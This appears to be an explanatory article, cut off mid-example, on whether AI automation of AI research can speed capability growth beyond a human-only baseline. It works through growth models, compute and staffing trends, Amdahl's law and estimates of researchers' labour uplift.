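# Can AI-assisted research make AI capabilities grow faster than human investment alone would?

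## What would it mean for AI to make AI progress faster?

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a developer runs it on a large body of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. For years people did all the research behind each new model, and models improved steadily because companies kept adding researchers and computing power. AI systems now do part of that research. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose the ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Delegating research to AI in this way is called AI research and development (R&D) automation.

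AI makes AI progress faster if the actual rate of progress exceeds a human-only baseline, the rate that growing staff and computing power would have produced if AI did none of the research. Automating research doesn't necessarily have this effect, since a company could hand half its research to AI, employ half as many people and progress at the same pace as before. Nobody can observe the human-only baseline, so every estimate of AI's effect depends on reconstructing it.

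### What goes into a better model

Developers can improve a model by using more computing power, usually with more data, or by using better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the effect of computing power with two early OpenAI models. GPT-3 was little more than a larger GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A company can get more of it by spending more on chips, or by waiting for chips that provide more computing power for the same money.

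Software here covers nearly everything else: the model's structure, the training procedure, the methods for obtaining good data, and the tools that let the finished model browse the web or check its own work. Researchers often call all of this "algorithms."

Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of changes and testing them. Testing means training small models or parts of large ones, which takes computing power (experiment compute). AI systems that help with this work are the newest input to it, and they need chips too, because running a finished model takes computing power (inference compute) every time someone uses it. A developer therefore has to divide its chips among the next big training run, experiments, AI workers and paying customers.

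### Why progress is a slope

The standard measure of progress in algorithms is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months.

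Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who trains with ten times the computing power, using algorithms four times as efficient, has forty times the effective compute. The measure is convenient because it combines hardware and algorithmic improvements in one unit, but it doesn't capture abilities that earlier models lacked entirely. Forethought's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation. Most users would call that a large advance, but it barely changes effective compute.

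Quantities that grow by a factor of 700 are hard to read on an ordinary chart. Anything that doubles every year looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upwards, although its growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same height, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. Steady doubling becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Faster progress means a steeper line, and if the growth rate keeps rising, the line bends upwards.

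Capability has no natural unit that one could count in doublings, so the research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure it. The index combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between models and changes in the rate at which scores rise are meaningful. Epoch AI found that the best score among ordinary models had risen by 6 points a year. After OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models in September 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the best score rose by 14 points a year. By this measure progress more than doubled in speed, though the faster rise alone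 does not reveal the cause. The index's main weakness is that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, and the ECI then overstates what the model can do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR rates each task by how long people need for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that would take a person five hours, which does not mean that it can work alone for five hours. METR (2026) estimated that horizons grew roughly sixfold in the nine months after it introduced the method, doubling about every three and a half months. When Epoch launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so equal steps on the index matched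 roughly equal multiples of task length.

The time horizon is a flawed measure because equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks hardly got harder for the models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but difficulty climbed steadily outside that range. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of models would seem to improve faster while moving through the 2-to-30-minute range, even with no change in the underlying research.

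Even so, METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which remains untested.

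A steep trend on coding tasks may also overstate how fast AI is improving as a researcher, because much of research consists of choosing what to try, and nobody can check such a choice automatically. In November 2026 METR added some open-ended tasks, including one that asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

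### The loop

AI could steepen these lines through a feedback loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divide this loop into two steps.

1. Better AI adds research work. Each generation of systems can do more of the tasks in AI research, and do them faster, so the developer's effective workforce grows without hiring. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.
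2. That work yields better AI. The enlarged workforce finds more efficient algorithms, the same training compute then produces a more capable model, and the developer puts the new model to work on research.

The generation time is the time from one better system to the next one it helps to build. It can be short if the improvement is in software, because a developer can start using a better model almost as soon as it exists. Better chips also feed back into AI research, but designing them and building the factories takes years.

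Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and this feedback loop has not led to explosive growth. According to Chan and colleagues, AI differs in how much of the work it could do. People still do most of the designing when they use chip design tools, while AI systems could take over a growing share of the tasks and eventually all of them.

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the extreme case in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept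 of the Technological Singularity*).

Good's argument shows that the machine could find the next improvement, but not how long the search would take. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles the amount of research done per month, and that the first generation takes a year. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the last, every generation takes a year and progress is steady. If it needs three times as much, the generations take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress slows. If it needs only one and a half times as much, they take 12 months, then 9, then less than 7, and in theory infinitely many generations fit into four years. Good's conclusion holds only in the last case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later framed the question in similar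 terms, asking how fast a mind's intelligence would grow if it used that intelligence to improve itself.

### Three possible outcomes

In practice, companies keep adding people and chips while the loop runs. AI's contribution comes on top of that investment and could change the line in three ways. The table uses invented figures that start effective compute at 1 and assume human investment alone would double it every year.

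| Effective compute after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only baseline | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| One-off gain | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Steeper but constant slope | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Slope that keeps rising | 4 | 32 | 512 | 16,384 |

A one-off gain adds one extra doubling in the first year, after which the old pace returns. The line then runs parallel to the baseline, and every later milestone arrives a year early. A coding assistant that speeds researchers up once and never improves again could have this effect, because problems would soon get harder and take up the extra effort. A steeper but constant slope means two doublings every year instead of one, and AI's help has to keep growing to sustain that pace. In the last row, the pace itself rises, from two doublings in the first year to three in the second, then four and five.

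The three rows are identical after one year, so an early speed-up is compatible with all of them. Telling them apart takes either several more years of data or independent knowledge of how strong the loop is. An upward bend in the line would not be conclusive either, because companies might be raising their spending faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration with outside inputs held fixed, so that the growth rate must keep rising through AI's own contribution, without more people or compute. Even then, the acceleration might end when some input runs short.

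Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" to describe all of this. Cunningham and colleagues, who trace the term's popularity to Yudkowsky, note that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include a one-off gain. AISI uses it for AI research that needs no human intervention, without specifying how quickly capabilities improve. In the debate around Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the term is associated with a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM", meaning runaway growth in capabilities.

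Narrower terms help distinguish the claims. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work, without AI, to achieve what they achieve with it. A progress multiplier is how many times faster capabilities, or algorithms, improve than under the human-only baseline. The two numbers can differ widely, because researchers who write code three times as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to finish. Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising, which neither number measures. A software intelligence explosion, in a sense close to Chan and colleagues' usage, is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone and packs years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time, so an acceleration could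 transform the field without meeting their definition.

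## How fast can human investment alone push AI progress?

The human-only baseline depends on how fast companies add people and chips, and on how much progress those additions buy. Economists have a standard model of the second relationship, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth driven by research. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency:

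Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Ȧ is how much efficiency improves per unit of time, L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. In practice, λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make twice as much progress.

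The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

### Why a constant slope needs growing effort

The growth rate of efficiency, g_A, is Ȧ divided by A. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives:

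g_A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

When β is positive, the last factor shrinks as A rises. The growth rate therefore stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. The first of these grows at λ times the growth rate of labour, g_L, and the second at β times g_A. Setting them equal gives:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_L

Even steady exponential growth in efficiency therefore requires a workforce that grows exponentially. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and efficiency has been tripling every year. If the company stops hiring, efficiency grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

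The equation also implies that a burst of hiring gives a one-off gain. If a company doubles its staff once and then returns to its old growth rate, progress speeds up for a while and then falls back to its old rate. To make the line twice as steep permanently, the company has to double the exponential growth rate of its staff, from tripling every year to multiplying by nine every year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which also affects whether an AI-driven acceleration could sustain itself.

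Evidence that β is positive comes from many fields. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the results, stable growth in all of them has required ever more research effort. Chan and colleagues describe the same pattern in drug development. AI would be an exception if a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth in its capabilities.

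AI research needs chips as well as people, so Cunningham and colleagues replace L with a broader measure of research effort. This measure grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much companies spend on each input. For a human-only baseline, the inputs are staff and experiment compute.

### How fast the inputs have grown

| Input | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
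| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3x | 2023–2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Computing power of all available AI chips | 3.3x | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4x | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models | about 5x | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Length of leading training runs | 1.4x | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

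The staff figure counts all employees, so it tracks research labour only if researchers have stayed a constant share of the total. The two chip figures differ because one is for the total stock of chips and the other is for sales, which add to that stock. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and those purchases made the stock grow quickly for the next few years. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards the same rate.

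The leading AI companies have outpaced the industry by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing 4x a year, and OpenAI's is growing 3x.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the measure with the longest record, has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. The split is more even for leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their performance grew 2.5x a year, with 1.6x coming from more chips and 1.6x from better ones.

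Recent training compute is much less certain, because developers have disclosed little about it since 2024. Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The 5x trend may therefore overstate the compute used to train the newest models, even though the companies' total computing power was still growing rapidly.

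Judging by staff and chips together, research effort has roughly tripled every year. Both inputs have grown at similar rates, so this estimate depends little on how the two are weighted.

### How fast algorithms have improved

The most widely used estimate of what this effort achieved comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted standard texts. They then fitted a formula relating a model's score to its size, the amount of training data and its publication date, and used the effect of the date, after allowing for size and data, to measure algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), so efficiency rose nearly 3x a year.

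At that rate, better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. In a second calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in scores to greater scale and 5–40% to algorithms. Most of the progress in that period therefore came from compute, the input that money buys most directly.

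Other estimates are close to 3x or somewhat above it. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5x for the full set of training methods. Forethought averaged a slower estimate for training models with a faster one for running them, and settled on a doubling every six months, or 4x a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

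Despite this agreement, researchers disagree about what the number means. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much extra compute each model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains.

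The researchers found the missing gains when they varied the amount of compute. Before 2017, the usual design for a language model was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time, but the transformer, the design behind today's models, then replaced it. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target score, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

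Both changes help more at larger scale, so the rate of progress depends on the scale at which it is measured. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x at the frontier, though the original paper gives 2.1x at the frontier. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought as little as a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware.

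The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Suppose a company invents nothing new and trains ever larger models with one modern design. The design's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because the models are getting larger, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Some gains that look like the product of research may therefore be a delayed benefit of buying more chips.

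This argument's weak point is its extrapolation. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and Ho objects that the conclusions extend to scales about five orders of magnitude larger. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data and in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

Ho's own estimate for all of training is much higher, at 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He thinks better data explain much of it. In one early case, developers trained a small model on the outputs of a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. The estimate is a judgement, and Ho acknowledges that the evidence behind it is weak. His 2024 study wrongly assumed that every developer had equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could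 make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a still higher rate, 16x to 60x per year, for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least training compute any model has used so far to reach a given capability, including capabilities that models trained with more compute reached earlier. Developers who are catching up can copy methods that the leaders had to discover, so this rate may not apply to the leaders.

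The human-only baseline depends as much on the period covered as on the method. The 3x estimate uses models from before 2024, when AI did little of the research. The 10x estimate covers more of the training process, but it also draws on years when AI was already helping, so it may include some of AI's contribution. The 3x estimate therefore isolates human work better, but it is probably too low for a modern developer that relies heavily on post-training. Because the 10x estimate counts more of the training process, the difference between the two doesn't show that progress sped up.

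### Could more money steepen the slope?

Companies have sped up AI progress by spending more, as in 2023. A lasting speedup would require staff and computing power to grow even faster than they have been, but several limits are likely to slow that growth.

Researchers are the hardest input to increase. A company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.5x a year would have almost 500,000 after five years, roughly a 100-fold increase. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, according to Chan and colleagues. Hiring from rivals adds nothing to the total number of researchers, and very rapid hiring makes duplicated work more likely.

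AI investment can keep growing, but not at its current pace for long. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are already investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If Anthropic's compute spending, now about $40 billion a year, kept growing 4x a year, it would pass $2.5 trillion within three years. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI investment will "run out of GDP" because the economy does not grow fast enough to pay for it. Revenue from AI could postpone that point.

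Leading developers can also take a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. That leaves room for a few years of unusually fast growth. If their computing power grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about three years, after which they could grow no faster than the world total. They would also have to outbid or turn away customers, whose demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

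Electricity needs and local opposition also limit how fast investment can add computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that its electrical capacity has doubled every ten months, so each new largest data centre still needs far more electricity than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years.

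The most specific forecast of a slowdown is about the length of training runs. Developers have increased training compute partly by running their chips for longer. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, a 5x yearly increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6x. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but they would then reach the limits on capital and power sooner.

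Data may also become a constraint at about the same time. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, although developers are finding substitutes in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a model's answers.

None of these limits determines when growth must slow, but new chip capacity is already growing less than half as fast as in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. Over the next few years, growth in human investment is more likely to slow than to permanently speed up AI progress.

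### What a slowdown would do to the comparison

Slower investment would lower the human-only baseline. Suppose training compute has been growing 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute has been growing 12x. Then shortages of money and power slow growth in training compute to 2x a year and growth in research effort from 3x to 1.7x, and efficiency growth eventually falls to 1.7x as well. Effective compute would then grow only about 3.5x a year, which is half as steep on a logarithmic chart.

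If AI assistance made up the whole shortfall, effective compute would keep growing 12x a year. Progress in effective compute would then be twice as fast as people alone could have managed, a progress multiplier of 2. Someone who compared growth only with the past would miss AI's contribution, because the growth rate would not have changed.

The baseline would fall gradually. In the Jones model with λ and β both at 1, after the same fall in the growth of research effort, efficiency grows 2.5-fold in the first year, 2-fold in the second and 1.9-fold in the third, eventually slowing to 1.7-fold a year. During that slowdown, progress from earlier investment could be mistaken for AI's contribution.

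The drop could also be larger than the Jones model implies if better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T. If compute stopped growing, capability could not rise above T², however much human or AI researchers improved the algorithms.

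A more hopeful reading is that researchers developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stayed scarce, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. The historical data cannot settle which reading is right, because training compute grew throughout the period they cover.

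## How does faster research work become faster capability growth?

Under the assumptions worked through below, an AI tool that makes coding ten times faster makes capabilities grow only about 17–39% faster. Coding is just part of a researcher's work, and researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In addition, some capability growth comes from larger training runs, and better algorithms don't speed up that part.

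### From tasks to labour

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole program gains when one part of it runs faster, and the same arithmetic applies to a working week. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 weeks, so the researcher works 1/0.55 = 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 2. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the formula is:

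overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Using AI for more tasks can therefore help more than improving it at the tasks it already does. If the tenfold gain covered 90% of the week instead of half, the researcher would work 5.3 times as fast.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who published the growth model) extends this reasoning to research in general. In his model, AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. A parameter θ (theta) sets the strength of these bottlenecks. If θ is 1, the outputs of the tasks add up, so an enormous gain at one task produces an enormous gain overall. If θ is −1, the rate of progress is the harmonic mean of the outputs, the same kind of average as in Amdahl's law, and depends mostly on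 the slow tasks.

His model also lets a laboratory shift money from automated tasks to human ones. Suppose machines take up a third of the research budget and then become infinitely productive. With θ at −1, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(2/3) = 1.5. Spending the saved money on the remaining human tasks multiplies this by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If the machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, the limit would rise to 4, and if they took over 90% of those tasks, it would rise to 225. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of the human tasks, however good it is at them.

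The case for θ near −1 rests partly on a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. However, they compared teams of people, so the result may not apply to people working with machines. Benjamin Jones also points to his own field, economics, where a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. He expects weaker limits in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research is largely software design, but it also depends on experiments.

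Amdahl's law underestimates the gain in one respect, because it holds the mix of work fixed. When code takes less time to write, researchers write more of it and try things they would have skipped. Kwa (2026), in a note that some of his METR colleagues disagree with, estimated how much this extra code adds to output. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time, and code and other work multiply each other's value, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law gives about 1.8 for the same eightfold speed-up.

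The eightfold rise in code output is evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Under that bottleneck, researchers would have moved their spare time to the other work, and code output could at most have doubled. But Kwa acknowledges that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and that researchers may produce code of little value because it is easy or fun. Either would make the true gain smaller than 2.8.

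### Ten times the speed or ten times the staff

A claim that AI makes researchers "ten times as productive" can mean several things, which Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In his thought experiment, a company can either keep its AI tools or give them up and have every employee work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The company's serial labour acceleration, which is the same as labour uplift, is the value of X at which it would be indifferent between the two options. Parallel labour acceleration is defined the same way, except that the company gets X times as many employees with similar skills instead of faster ones.

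Both differ from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That number can be much higher, because people give AI jobs they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

Making a research team ten times as fast speeds up progress more than making it ten times as large, because researchers work in rounds, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. The faster team gets through ten rounds of its own work in the time that one used to take. A larger team can try more ideas in each round, but the round lasts as long as before, and people spend more time coordinating and duplicating one another's work.

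Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of speeding up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Multiplying a company's staff is worth a smaller speed-up when the company is already large. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the value of extra staff rises with headcount to the power 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 employees, but only to the power 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With these exponents, ten times the staff would be worth a fivefold speed-up at the smaller size and a twofold speed-up at the larger. The exponents are guesses, but they illustrate why a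 developer that can run a hundred thousand copies of an AI researcher should not expect a hundred thousand times the progress.

### From labour to algorithms

Faster researchers do not make chips run faster, so an uplift in labour produces a smaller increase in algorithmic progress. Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

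algorithmic progress multiplier = u^a · c^(1−a)

Here u is the labour uplift, c is experiment compute as a multiple of what the company would have had on the human-only baseline, and a is the weight on labour. The exponents add up to 1 because progress would be about ten times as fast if researchers worked ten times as fast and had ten times the experiment compute.

With equal weights on labour and compute, and no extra compute, a labour uplift of u multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by √u. A fourfold uplift doubles the rate, and a hundredfold uplift raises it tenfold. Additional labour helps less and less but always helps somewhat, because researchers can partly compensate for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats Cobb-Douglas as the middle case between inputs that replace each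 other easily and inputs that do so poorly. When they replace each other poorly, extra labour achieves much less.

Greenblatt's best guess for the weights is 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, but he considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. He expects the formula to work for increases of up to about thirtyfold and is less sure beyond that.

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies to test intuitions about how much labour matters when compute is fixed. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI developer and has a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute, but only a week, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has the same total compute too, but 50 years and 50 times the staff, all of them world-class. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to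 match what SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if losing that much labour slows progress at least tenfold, gaining even more should speed it up by a similar factor, and their best guess is 20. Giving labour and compute equal weights would yield a factor of 7 from the fiftyfold increase in working time alone.

One objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so a shortage of either could hurt more than a surplus helps. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, while one with a hundred times the usual water gains little. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so there is no narrow range in which the two inputs are in balance. This history is a weak test of their claim, because companies were adding staff and chips together, whereas AI would increase labour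 while compute followed its previous trend.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a developer whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. If labour and compute have equal weights, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes a ninefold labour uplift when compute stays at its baseline, but only a threefold uplift when compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that such an increase in compute would bring AI's own share of Anthropic's recent acceleration below half.

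### From algorithms to capabilities

Effective compute also depends on training compute, which AI assistance with software does not directly increase. If training compute grows at g_T doublings per year and algorithmic efficiency grows at g_A, effective compute grows at g_T + g_A doublings per year.

Suppose AI makes algorithms improve k times as fast and leaves the growth of training compute unchanged. Effective compute then grows at g_T + k·g_A. For this to be m times the old rate, it must equal m·(g_T + g_A), which gives:

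k = m + (m − 1) · g_T/g_A

To double the overall rate, algorithms must therefore improve k = 2 + g_T/g_A times as fast. The g_T/g_A term is there because algorithms have to make up for training compute, which is growing no faster than before. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, k is 3. If algorithms contributed two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, k is 2.5. If training compute grew 5x a year and algorithms 3x, as in the longer historical records, k is about 3.5.

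In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, applies this reasoning to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capability growth at the company had roughly doubled. Cotra estimates that a doubling caused by software would require algorithms to improve about 2.5–3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights, the labour uplift is the square of these numbers, or 4–9x.

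A fourfold uplift, the lower end of that range, makes algorithms improve twice as fast. If algorithms previously contributed between half and two-thirds of overall progress, that speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.5–1.7. Cotra's figures imply that a full doubling requires an uplift of 6–9x.

The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. This table shows the labour uplift needed to double the growth rate of effective compute if experiment compute stays at its baseline.

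| Weight on labour | Algorithms must improve 2.5x as fast | 3x as fast | 3.5x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21x | 39x | 65x |
| 0.5 | 6.3x | 9x | 12x |
| 0.55 | 5.3x | 7.4x | 9.8x |
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 4.8x | 6.0x |

Published estimates of the labour uplift needed to double overall progress differ for the same reason. Greenblatt's preferred weights give 5.3x, and he reports a figure of about 8x for the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's figure appears to be about 40x. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain in a survey, and the company wrote in its April 2026 safety report for the Mythos Preview model that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Redwood Research published Greenblatt's objection that a 40x uplift would do much more than double progress. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, Anthropic's figure makes sense only if the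 weight on labour is about 0.3 or lower, or if the gain that staff reported as fourfold was a much smaller labour uplift.

Kwa gives a lower threshold of about 3.5x, but this is the uplift needed to double algorithmic progress alone. Leaving out training compute makes a doubling look considerably easier to reach.

If AI makes coding ten times faster and coding takes half of a researcher's time, research labour becomes 1.8 times as productive by Amdahl's law, or √10 ≈ 3.2 times if researchers take full advantage of the faster coding. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, algorithms then improve 1.35 or 1.78 times as fast. If training compute contributes half of overall progress, effective compute grows 1.17 or 1.39 times as fast. An AI tool can therefore greatly change how researchers work and still have an effect on capabilities that is hard to detect in a year or two of data.

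### Why a fixed uplift wears off

These conversions apply when the uplift first arrives. If the uplift then stays constant, its effect on the growth rate fades, as the effect of a one-time burst of hiring does.

The growth model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, labour is the only input, and algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year. To sustain that pace, the company must increase its staff 2.5-fold each year, and it continues to do so. It then adopts an AI system that is permanently worth a tenfold increase in staff but never improves.

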